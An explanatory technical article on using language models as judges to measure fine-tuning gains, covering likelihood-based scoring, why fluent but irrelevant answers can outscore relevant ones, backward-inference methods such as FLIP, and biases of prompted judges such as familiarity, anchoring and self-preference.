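# Language models as judges of instruction-tuned outputs: fluent but irrelevant answers and the measurement of fine-tuning gains

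## Base models, instruction tuning and language models as judges

A judge is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other language models. Researchers use judges to find out whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, has improved a model whose answers are too long or too varied for a simple program to mark. A judge's scores give an estimate of the fine-tuning gain, which is the difference in quality between the fine-tuned model and the model it came from. The estimate can be wrong because judges sometimes give high marks to answers that read well but are false or unrelated to the instruction.

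Take the instruction "Name the author of *Pride and Prejudice*" and three answers to it:

- Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, which came out in 1813.
- Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, which came out in 1813.
- The Thames rises in Gloucestershire and flows through Oxford and London to the North Sea.

Fluency is how well a text reads, whatever it says, and on fluency there is nothing to choose between these answers. Relevance is whether an answer addresses the instruction. The Austen and Brontë answers do and the Thames answer doesn't. Correctness is whether what an answer says is true, or does what the instruction asked. The Brontë answer fails on correctness. The Thames answer is an odder case, since everything in it is true and it is still worthless as an answer. (Anyone can make more like it by taking a good answer to one question and putting it under another. The result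 is a swapped answer, and it tests whether a judge checks relevance at all.)

### What instruction tuning changes

A base model, also called a pretrained model, is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text (a word or part of a word). Given an instruction, it continues the text. The continuation of "Name the author of *Pride and Prejudice*" might be the answer, or it might be "Name the author of *Emma*", because such lines often appear in lists of quiz questions.

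Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives real outputs from two models for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, correctly produced "George W. Bush", but then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organizations, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009, so its output doesn't look like an answer even though it contains the fact. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, answered in two sentences with the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

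An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to answer instructions. The first stage of this training still uses next-token prediction, but on instructions paired with good answers. A chat template, a fixed layout with special markers, shows where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. The loss excludes the instruction's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

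Instruction tuning can work quickly. In an exercise that comes with Lambert's book, readers tune a base model of about one billion parameters on No Robots, a set of roughly 10,000 human-written examples. Before training, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts briefly and stops where it should. So few steps probably add little knowledge of English novels, and Lambert describes this stage as mostly teaching format. But Lambert rejects the wider claim that everything after pretraining is style, since reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, for instance, raises base models' scores on a range of reasoning tests. A fine-tuning gain may therefore be in format, ability or both, and measurements should distinguish between them.

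### Why string matching fails on open-ended answers

A program that grades the *Pride and Prejudice* question by looking for the string "Jane Austen" can make mistakes. If it requires an exact match, it rejects "Austen", and if it accepts the name anywhere in the answer, it passes "Charlotte Brontë wrote it, not Jane Austen". Lambert warns that scores can drop sharply when a model's answers aren't in the format the program expects, which is a particular problem for base models because they have no question-and-answer format.

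Answers to open-ended instructions can't be checked by looking for a particular string. One benchmark question asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE instead count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, a known good answer to the same instruction. The machine-learning writer Raschka points out that BLEU-style matching ignores synonyms and rewording. It can also give a false answer a high score. The Brontë answer, for example, shares nine of its eleven words with the Austen answer. Newer metrics compare meanings instead of words, but they still need references that cover the range of valid answers, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) note in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that such a set is difficult to collect.

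A language-model judge's advantage over matching metrics depends on the task. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, scored 450 model responses to programming tasks by hand and checked which automatic methods agreed with those scores. On translating code between programming languages, the best language-model judge reached a correlation of 81 with the human scores (100 would be perfect), against 34 for ChrF++, one of the better matching metrics. On writing code from a description, the gap was small, 69 against 65.

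### Two ways for a language model to judge

One way to judge an answer with a language model is to measure its likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the answer given the instruction. The researcher runs the instruction and the finished answer through the model, which generates no text, and records the likelihood, usually as a logarithm. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) builds on this method, with the premise that a good text is a more probable continuation of an instruction than a bad one.

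The other way is to prompt the judge to evaluate the answer. The judge receives the instruction and the answer and writes a judgment, from which a program extracts the score. Wang and colleagues call the two approaches probability-based and output-based. Some companies don't release their models' probabilities, which rules out the probability-based approach for those models. A prompted judge can also give reasons, while a probability comes with no explanation. But a prompted judge has to follow an instruction, and base models are bad at that.

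People use the phrase "pretrained judge" for both a base model that supplies probabilities and an off-the-shelf instruction-tuned model prompted for a verdict. Fu and colleagues, for example, call all 19 of their scoring models "pre-trained", though GPT-2 and OPT are base models while FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 were instruction-tuned. Readers therefore have to check which model the researchers used and how they got a score from it.

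Most judges in use are instruction-tuned models prompted for a verdict. These include all seven judges in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) and all nine in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), although the models those nine evaluate include base models. Some groups also fine-tune a judge on human preferences. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, note that this may cost extra and that such judges generalize less well to unfamiliar data.

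### Scores, comparisons and win rates

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes judging as a function *R* = *J*(*C*₁, …, *C*ₙ), where *J* is the judge, the *C*s are the candidate answers and *R* is the result. In pointwise scoring (*n* = 1), the judge gives a single answer a score or a pass/fail verdict. In pairwise comparison (*n* = 2), the judge picks the better answer or declares a tie.

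The usual pointwise prompt lists several qualities but requests a single score. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tell their judge to consider six qualities, including relevance and accuracy, and then give a rating from 1 to 10. They acknowledge that this combines separate dimensions into one metric. A 6 could mean a clumsy answer that correctly names Austen or a polished one that wrongly names Brontë. Fu and colleagues instead score fluency, relevance and correctness separately, with a definition of each in the prompt.

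Pairwise comparison detects smaller differences, and Zheng and colleagues expect its results to change less when the judge model changes. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (20 models make 190 pairs), and the order of the answers can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Researchers therefore run both orders or randomise them.

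A fixed opponent solves the problem of numbers, because each model then needs comparing with only one other. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that a model wins, with a tie usually counting as half. A model with 280 wins, 40 ties and 180 losses over 500 instructions has a win rate of 60%. Some judges return a degree of preference instead of a winner. In *JudgeArena* (2026), a software library for running judges, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues have the judge score both answers from 0 to 10 and turn the two scores into a probability that answer B is better:

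P(B better than A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(s_B − s_A)))

If B scores 8 and A scores 6, the probability is about 0.65. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all instructions.

Either format can include a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one for factual tasks, where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. If the reference is "Jane Austen", the judge only has to compare the names to mark the Brontë answer wrong.

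### The benchmarks of 2023 and what is in use in 2026

MT-Bench, from 2023, has 80 questions, each with an opening request and a follow-up. GPT-4 scores the answer to each turn from 1 to 10, and a model's result is the average over all 160 turns.

AlpacaEval, also from 2023, has 805 instructions and compares every model's answers with those of the same baseline model, which by 2024 was GPT-4 Turbo. It reports a win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

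Both are still in use. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists them among the standard tests of chat ability, and JudgeArena runs both, along with Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, now in version 2.0. The judges have changed more than the questions. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which several of these benchmarks relied on, and Lushtaku and colleagues warn that such retirements make older results impossible to reproduce. They use newer models as judges, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash.

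Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested how steady such a benchmark is by having GPT-4.1 judge the same answers three times under the same conditions. The answers were responses to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0 from GPT-4.1 mini and its opponent, o3-mini. GPT-4.1 mini's overall score was 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Between any two runs, about 21% of the prompts changed outcome (a win, a tie or a loss), but the changes mostly cancelled out in the average. A reported fine-tuning gain of one point on a benchmark like this could therefore come from rerunning the judge alone.

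The usual argument for trusting a judge is that it agrees with people, but the level of agreement depends heavily on which models are compared. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Their models ranged from GPT-4 down to the base model LLaMA-13B, and agreement dropped to about 70% for models of similar strength. Lushtaku and colleagues tested judges on 20 recent models that are much closer in strength. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and their prompted judges reached only 0.11 to 0.17. People find these comparisons hard too, since kappa was about 0.2 when the researchers re-annotated 200 instructions by hand.

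### Sensitivity and specificity

For a judge that gives pass/fail verdicts (or scores with a pass mark), sensitivity and specificity show whether it tends to fail good answers or pass bad ones, which an agreement figure doesn't show. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails.

Suppose a judge grades 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. It passes 92 of the good answers and fails 60 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 92% and its specificity is 60%. Its pass rate is 66% (132 of 200), although only half the answers are good. A judge that passed every answer would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, but it would still be right 90% of the time on a test where 90% of the answers were good.

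Specificity also depends on which kinds of bad answers the test includes. If 50 of the 100 were false, like the Brontë answer, and 50 were irrelevant, like the Thames answer, a specificity of 60% could mean that the judge rejected 40 of the false answers and 20 of the irrelevant ones, or the other way round. A researcher has to count the two kinds separately to find out which.

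## Scoring an answer by its probability

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so it also assigns one to any finished answer. GPTScore, the method that Fu and colleagues built on this fact, adds up the logarithms:

GPTScore(y) = w₁ log p(y₁ | x) + w₂ log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + wₘ log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the answer, and the w's are weights. Fu and colleagues give all tokens equal weight. With every weight set to 1, the score is log p(y|x), the log probability of the whole answer. In natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 adds −0.7 to the score and one with probability 0.01 adds −4.6, so a few unlikely words can determine the score.

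The prompt describes the task and the quality that the researcher wants to measure. To score a summary for fluency, for example, the researcher writes a prompt requesting a fluent and grammatical summary of the article, then appends the summary. The score is only the probability that the model assigns to the summary given that prompt.

A model plausibly gives good answers a higher probability than bad ones, since it learns from text in which people mostly answer the question they were asked. But an answer can also be probable for reasons unrelated to the question. More training in following instructions doesn't necessarily make a model a better scorer. Fu and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, did worse as a scorer than text-davinci-001 in most of their tests, and they don't explain why.

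### Length normalisation

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so adding a token never raises an answer's total log probability. If the answer "Jane Austen" has two tokens with log probabilities of −1 each, its total is −2. If a full sentence naming Austen has twelve tokens at −0.5 each, its total is −6, so it scores lower even though each of its tokens is more probable.

Length normalisation divides the sum by the number of tokens. The averages are −1 for the name and −0.5 for the sentence, which reverses the order. Many researchers report the same quantity as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of minus the average, so a low perplexity means a probable text. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) lists a related measure, SLOR, which subtracts the log probability that word frequency alone would give the text before dividing by length,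 so that a text isn't penalised for containing rare words.

Averaging can instead bias the score towards long answers. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that tokens late in a text are more probable than early ones, presumably because more context precedes them. After the twentieth token, the average log probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens. Stock openings such as "To solve this problem" also had high probabilities. A stock opening and extra length can therefore raise an answer's average.

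### Familiar text and relevant text

Length normalisation leaves a larger problem in place. The log probability of an answer splits into two terms:

log p(y|x) = log p(y) + log [p(y|x) / p(y)]

The first term is the log probability of the answer without the instruction. It is high for answers with common words, regular grammar and phrases that appear often in the training data. Only the second term, called pointwise mutual information, depends on the instruction. It measures how much the instruction changes the answer's log probability, and is positive if the instruction makes the answer more probable, zero if it makes no difference and negative if it makes the answer less probable.

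This example reuses the instruction "Name the author of *Pride and Prejudice*" with two new answers. "Austen, Jane, she it was the book who wrote" is relevant but awkward, while "Thank you for your message, and have a great day" is fluent but irrelevant. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Familiarity (first term) | Link to the instruction (second term) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward, relevant | −32 | +10 | −22 |
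| Fluent, irrelevant | −18 | −1 | −19 |

The irrelevant answer's log probability is 3 higher, which makes it about 20 times as probable as the relevant one. It scores 11 lower on the link to the instruction but 14 higher on familiarity. If both answers are ten tokens long, dividing by length gives −2.2 for the relevant answer and −1.9 for the irrelevant one, so the irrelevant answer still scores higher.

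A better-written relevant answer, with a first term of −24, would total −14 and easily outscore the irrelevant one. The score ranks the answers wrongly when they differ more in familiarity than in their link to the instruction.

Probability can help separate a true answer from a false one when their wording is otherwise the same. "Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*" and "Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*" differ only in the name, so a model that has learned who wrote the novel will probably score the Austen answer higher. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) describes a way to use this. A researcher writes a template such as "Albert Einstein won [award] in [year] for [contribution]" and adds up the probabilities of the words in the brackets. Because the rest of the wording is fixed, it can't affect the comparison. Open-ended answers rarely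 share so much wording, so a fluent false answer can score higher than a clumsy true one.

### How likelihood compares with human ratings

If likelihood mostly measures familiarity, it should correlate better with human ratings of fluency than with ratings of relevance. *ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) provides a test on machine-written summaries of news articles, using probabilities from instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with human ratings was 0.54 for fluency and 0.33 for relevance. The gap was nearly the same with the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, at 0.54 and 0.34.

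The test provides limited evidence about irrelevant answers because every summary was an attempt to summarise the right article, and raters judged relevance by whether the summary had picked out the important content. The highest correlation, 0.59, was for consistency with the article, so likelihood was measuring more than good prose.

A translation example from the same work shows how one word can decide a ranking. The Chinese source asks where to find a product's anti-counterfeiting mark. Human raters put "Where is the anti-counterfeiting logo" first and "Where is the anti-counterfeiting product" second. Qwen 2.5 3B gave "product" about six times the probability of "logo" and so reversed the order. A third candidate, "What Is The National Debt Limit", was fluent but unrelated to the source, and it came last by a wide margin, evidently because its irrelevance outweighed its fluency.

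Wang, Larionov and colleagues also tested whether the scorer overrates probable text. For each text, they subtracted the human score from the automatic score and correlated the difference with the text's likelihood. A correlation of zero would mean no such bias, and for Llama 3.1 8B on summaries it was 0.38. To reduce the bias, they used a second, weaker model. At each token, they subtracted a tenth of its probability from the stronger model's and took the logarithm of the absolute difference. With Llama 3.2 3B as the weaker model, the bias fell to 0.24 and the correlation with relevance ratings rose to 0.37. The correlation with fluency ratings also rose, to 0.58, so the gap between the relevance and fluency correlations hardly changed.

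*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) compared perplexity with prompted judges on eight datasets that people had rated. Perplexity correlated better with the human ratings on criteria about the text itself, such as fluency (0.51, against 0.44 for prompted scores). It correlated much worse on conversations (0.19, against 0.43 for a prompt with a full scoring guide) and on step-by-step reasoning (0.16 against 0.39). Flask, a set of knowledge and problem-solving tasks, was an exception, with perplexity slightly ahead (0.45 against 0.41). Perplexity is therefore a reasonable measure of how well a text reads but does not reliably measure whether it serves its purpose.

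### The response-ranking test

A more direct way to check for relevance is to put a good answer to some other question next to the right one. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, did this with pairs drawn from Alpaca, a set of instructions with responses. For each pair they asked whether

p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

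where the other response belongs to a different, randomly chosen instruction. It is a swapped answer, so both responses read well and only one is relevant.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 74.5% | 74.3% |

The figures are the share of pairs in which the right response was more probable, and a score that ignored the instruction would get 50%. So the base models had already learned which responses go with which instructions, and tuning on about a thousand examples did not improve this. This version of OLMo showed the same pattern as Llama-2, although its developers had not intentionally included instruction data in pretraining. That makes it less likely that the result comes from such data, which developers now often include.

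Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model ranks the right response above the wrong one but follows instructions badly because it ranks text that isn't a response, such as another quiz question, above both. If so, training that raises the probability of responses in general would be enough to make it follow instructions. They found that a model trained on responses alone, without the instructions, won about 43% of comparisons with an instruction-tuned model.

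The pairs that went wrong matter more for judging. Llama-2-7B gave the swapped answer the higher probability in 19.6% of all pairs. A person would rarely make this mistake, because a randomly chosen response is usually about another subject. In terms of the two-part formula, the swapped answer was so much more familiar that the effect of the instruction didn't make up the difference.

A swapped answer can score higher partly because it is shorter. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole responses without adjusting for the number of tokens. Suppose one instruction asks for an essay, and the swapped answer is the single word "Positive", from a question about the mood of a film review. The essay might have a log probability of −200 and the word −12, so the word scores higher however good the essay is. The figure of 19.6% therefore reflects both length and fluency. It shows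 that raw probability often fails to detect irrelevance, but not how much of the failure is due to fluency.

### Removing the familiarity term

Since the first term causes the trouble, a researcher can drop it and rank answers by the second. Bayes' rule gives this term another meaning:

p(y|x) / p(y) = p(x|y) / p(x)

All the answers respond to the same instruction, so p(x) is the same for each and doesn't affect their order. Ranking by the second term therefore gives the same order as ranking by p(x|y), the probability of the instruction given the answer. In the invented example, the awkward answer about Austen now scores 11 higher than the thank-you message, which means the instruction is about 60,000 times as probable given that answer as it is given the message.

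A researcher can compute the new score in two ways. One is to run the answer through the model with and without the instruction, then subtract the second log probability from the first. The other is to put the answer first and measure the probability of the instruction after it. If the probabilities were exact, both methods would rank answers to an instruction the same way. A real language model's estimates may give different rankings, because questions come before answers far more often than after them in its training text.

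Removing the first term also removes the reward for good writing, so a garbled answer that contains the right words can beat a clear one. A copy of the instruction would score highest, since it predicts the instruction perfectly. The new score measures relevance, so a researcher who also cares about fluency has to measure that separately.

### Guessing the instruction from the answer

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into FLIP, a method that needs no access to probabilities. FLIP gives a language model only the answer and the prompt "Infer a single instruction that would most plausibly generate the given response." A program then scores the answer by how similar the guess is to the real instruction. The method uses one guess in place of the whole distribution p(x|y), which is reasonable if the answer is detailed enough to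 point to one instruction.

The measure of similarity is F1, which for two texts is twice the number of words they share, divided by their total number of words. Suppose the Austen answer leads to the guess "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" The guess has five words, the real instruction has seven, and they share three, so the score is 6/12, or 0.5. If the Thames answer leads to "Describe the course of the River Thames", the two texts share only "the" and "of", and the score is 4/14, or about 0.29. (Small words keep it above zero.)

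Wang, Brahman and colleagues tested FLIP on RewardBench2, where a judge picks the best of four responses, so guessing scores 25%. They used 13 instruction-tuned models with at most 8 billion parameters and compared FLIP with three ways of prompting the same models for a verdict. The table gives average accuracy, with the best of the three prompting methods in each row.

| Part of the benchmark | Best prompted judge | FLIP |
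|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 27.3% | 59.6% |
| Factuality | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 27.2% |
| Precise instruction following | 18.0% | 23.3% |
| Average of all four | 21.0% | 34.5% |

Nearly all of the useful gain is in Focus, which tests relevance. FLIP scores only just above chance on factuality and mathematics, and below chance on precise instructions. The researchers report a 79.6% improvement over prompted judges that mostly did worse than chance.

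The advantage also shrinks in large models, because they can already recognise an off-topic answer when prompted. On Focus, FLIP raised OLMo 2 13B from 24.6% to 71.3%, but GPT-4.1 only from 73.4% to 75.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 76% to 77.7%. Backward inference is mainly useful for checking relevance with models too small to judge well.

FLIP scores low on factuality because a false answer can lead the model to guess the same question as a true one. From "Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*", the model guesses "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?", just as it does from the Austen answer, so both score 0.5. FLIP does catch some false answers. In one of the researchers' examples, the question is which animal symbolises the United States and the answer is pandas. The model guesses that the question was about China, and the score falls. This works when the false answer would be true of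 another question and doesn't restate the original, because restating it would let the model recover the instruction.

The method doesn't suit some kinds of answer. The researchers left out the part of RewardBench2 with one-word answers, which contain too little information to work from, and the part on safety, where the right response is often a refusal. Repeating the instruction in an answer can also inflate its score. When the researchers inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into a bad answer, FLIP's accuracy fell, but it stayed higher than the prompted judges' accuracy under similar attacks.

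### Judging ability in base models

The response-ranking test shows that pretraining teaches a model which answers belong to which questions. *Generalist Reward Models* (2025) goes further, arguing that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward model, which scores the quality of answers. If so, likelihood scores may be weak because of how researchers extract the model's judgment.

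In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of computing a reward for an answer with a language model. Both start from the same model and train on the same pairs of answers, in which one answer is marked as better. One computes the reward from the probability of the answer's tokens, relative to their probability before the training. The other applies a linear function to the model's hidden representation, the list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt and the answer. The probability-based version was worse at ranking answers after the researchers paraphrased or translated them. They attribute this to its dependence on particular tokens. Raising the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it.

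The same work shows that a model can rank answers without being able to write them. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small base model, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The model's probabilities distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, but it couldn't produce a single correct route.

Another option is to measure the probability of a verdict instead of the answer's own words. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave Llama 3 base models a question, a proposed answer and the words "I think this Claim is", to be completed with "True" or "False". Asked directly, the models were often no better than chance, even with a carefully designed prompt. The researchers then had the models label many claims together, without any human labels, and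 searched for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The search typically starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns a higher probability given the other labeled claims, and repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both marked true. It usually keeps the change only if the score rises. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could get a high score by giving every claim the same label.

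On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, training the model on the resulting labels worked as well as training it on correct ones. The base models therefore held information about correctness that a direct question didn't bring out. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why such methods work, proving that searching for labels that fit together is equivalent to searching for the labels with the shortest description. But the method can only find distinctions that the model already treats as important, and it did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun.

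Gadetsky and colleagues use verdict probabilities to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. They place a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability of the signs. Scoring many solutions together during training raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points over scoring each one separately. The model was an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5, so this result doesn't show what a base model can do.

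The most direct claim about base models comes from Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*. They showed Qwen3-4B-Base a few examples, then had it answer an instruction and predict the marks from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They measured agreement as (1 − average error/9)², which is 1 for perfect prediction. The model scored 0.63 on one dataset and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three others, an average error of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points. On the first dataset, GPT-5.4's mark was among the model's five most probable marks, of the ten possible, 77% of the time, against 50% for random choice. Llama-3-8B-Base scored only 0.50 for agreement on that dataset.

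Random choice is an easy standard to beat because marks cluster. A model that always predicted a typical mark could come close to many of them without assessing the answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well such a constant guess would do, but they do report that the base model predicted middling marks better than very high or very low ones. The marks also came from another language model, with no human ratings to check them against.

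Their two published examples add to the doubt. In one, the base model wrote that the AK-47 is a bullpup rifle, a design with the magazine behind the trigger, which is false. Its five predicted marks included 8 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. GPT-5.4 gave the answer 2, 1 and 8. In the other, the model gave poor advice about a flashcard program that kept crashing, and it predicted the same five marks. GPT-5.4 gave that answer 2 for helpfulness, 2 for correctness and 8 for coherence. In both cases the base model predicted the coherence mark correctly but greatly overestimated helpfulness and correctness.

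## Why a prompted judge favours fluent text

A prompted judge generates a verdict instead of computing a score directly from the answer's probability, as GPTScore does. Judges still tend to give probable, well-presented text higher marks than people do. They process wording and content together, and the wording can affect the result at several points between the prompt and the final score.

### From the prompt to the score

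Suppose a researcher asks a judge to rate an answer for correctness from 1 to 9. The prompt contains the criterion, the scale, the instruction and the answer. The researcher may also ask the judge to write out its reasoning before scoring. To give the score, the judge computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 form a distribution over scores.

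The simplest way to read the score is to take the most probable digit. The alternative is to average the digits, weighting each by its probability:

mean score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 9 × p(9)

The two methods can disagree, as in this invented example:

| | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Most probable score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Answer B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.7 |

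A judge's score can be its most probable digit or the mean of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. Two responses can tie on the most probable digit and still have different means. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares these methods on RewardBench, where each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. When GPT-4o scored each response separately without written reasoning, the mean picked the better one 88% of the time and the most probable digit 84%. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 79.3% and 72.2%.

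Written reasoning narrows the distribution of a judge's scores, because the judge follows one line of argument before it gives a score. On RewardBench, reasoning cut the spread of GPT-4o's scores by more than half. It didn't reliably improve accuracy, though. When Wang, Zhang and Choi had judges give scores and used the mean, accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

Surface features outside the answer's text, such as a date label, can influence a judge's verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one response as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels. On one dataset, this moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points towards the response with the newer date.

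Fluency affects the score mainly through the answer itself. The network that produces the score processes every token of the answer, including headings, stock phrases and padding, and no separate step extracts the content first. If the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring, an early remark that the answer is clear and well organised probably makes a high score more likely.

A judge model is also more likely to give some scores than others, whatever text it is scoring. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for scores from 1 to 100. The judges used 90 and 95 far more often than 92, and almost never went below 60. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* shows that newer judges are still sensitive to the choice of numbers. Gemma 4 31B gave 98% of summaries the same score when it saw the same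 prompt twice. When the scale was reversed, so that 1 meant excellent, only 81% of its scores matched the originals after conversion. GPT-5.4 was less affected, with 86% matching on the repeated prompt and 82% on the reversed scale.

### Likelihood bias

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, define likelihood bias as a judge's tendency to overrate probable text and underrate improbable text, compared with human ratings. To measure it, they put the judge's and human scores on the same scale, then compute Spearman's rank correlation between each text's log probability and the judge's score minus the human score. *ContrastScore* uses a similar measure, but in this paper the judge writes its score in reply to a prompt.

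The bias should be strongest for criteria that have little to do with fluency. Covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, shows why:

cov(likelihood, judge − human) = cov(likelihood, judge) − cov(likelihood, human)

Suppose that a judge gives polished text an extra point on every criterion. People also rate polished text higher for fluency, so on that criterion the extra point largely matches their ratings. People rating relevance have no reason to add the point, so it remains as an error in the judge's relevance scores. This holds only roughly for rank correlations.

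Ohi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B as judges of sentences that computer systems had written from structured facts. They calculated each judge's score as the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each score's token.

| Criterion | Bias of GPT-3.5 | Bias of Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Data coverage | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.21 |
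| Text structure | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Both judges were most biased when scoring relevance, as the argument predicts. The other results fit the argument less well. Llama 2's bias was almost the same for correctness as for fluency. In a second task, correcting grammatical errors, GPT-3.5 had a bias of 0.46 on grammar, where the argument predicts a smaller bias because grammar is a property of the text alone.

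OpenAI didn't provide GPT-3.5's probabilities, so the researchers used Llama 2's for both judges. The GPT-3.5 column therefore shows a preference for text to which Llama 2 assigns a high probability. The researchers tried to reduce the bias by putting eight strongly biased cases in the prompt, with the human scores as the right answers. The bias on relevance fell to 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and 0.15 for Llama 2.

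### Familiarity and anchoring

Stureborg and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4 and called it familiarity bias. They used SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries with expert ratings, and calculated the average perplexity of the summaries at each score (low perplexity means probable text). Summaries that GPT-4 gave 1 out of 5 for relevance had an average perplexity of 8.4, and those it gave 5 averaged 5.5. The experts' relevance ratings also favoured more probable summaries, but much less strongly, with averages running from 7.5 to 6.3.

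GPT-4 tended to give lower relevance scores to summaries of articles with higher perplexity, meaning less predictable text. The experts' ratings showed no such link. If these articles were harder to summarise well, the experts should have rated their summaries lower too.

Anchoring is the influence of one score on the next. Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score summaries in a single reply for coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the summary agrees with the article), fluency and relevance. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human raters. GPT-4 wrote the coherence score first, which evidently drew the consistency score towards it.

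When a prompt asks for several scores at once and the judge scores writing quality first, a high mark for writing can raise the marks for relevance and correctness, even though the prompt defines them separately. In a test with GPT-3.5, coherence scores agreed best with the experts' scores when coherence came first (0.40) and less well when it came third (0.36) or fourth (0.37).

### Whether likelihood causes the score

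*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) later found the same correlation in ordinary chat, using 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. GPT-4 strongly preferred its own answers. It chose them 94.5% of the time when people did, but when people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time.

Wataoka and colleagues suspected that a judge favours its own answers because it finds them predictable. They couldn't get GPT-4's probabilities, so they tested six open models. Four of these favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and so did the Llama models in a follow-up. For most of the judges, this preference was about as strong whether or not the answer was their own.

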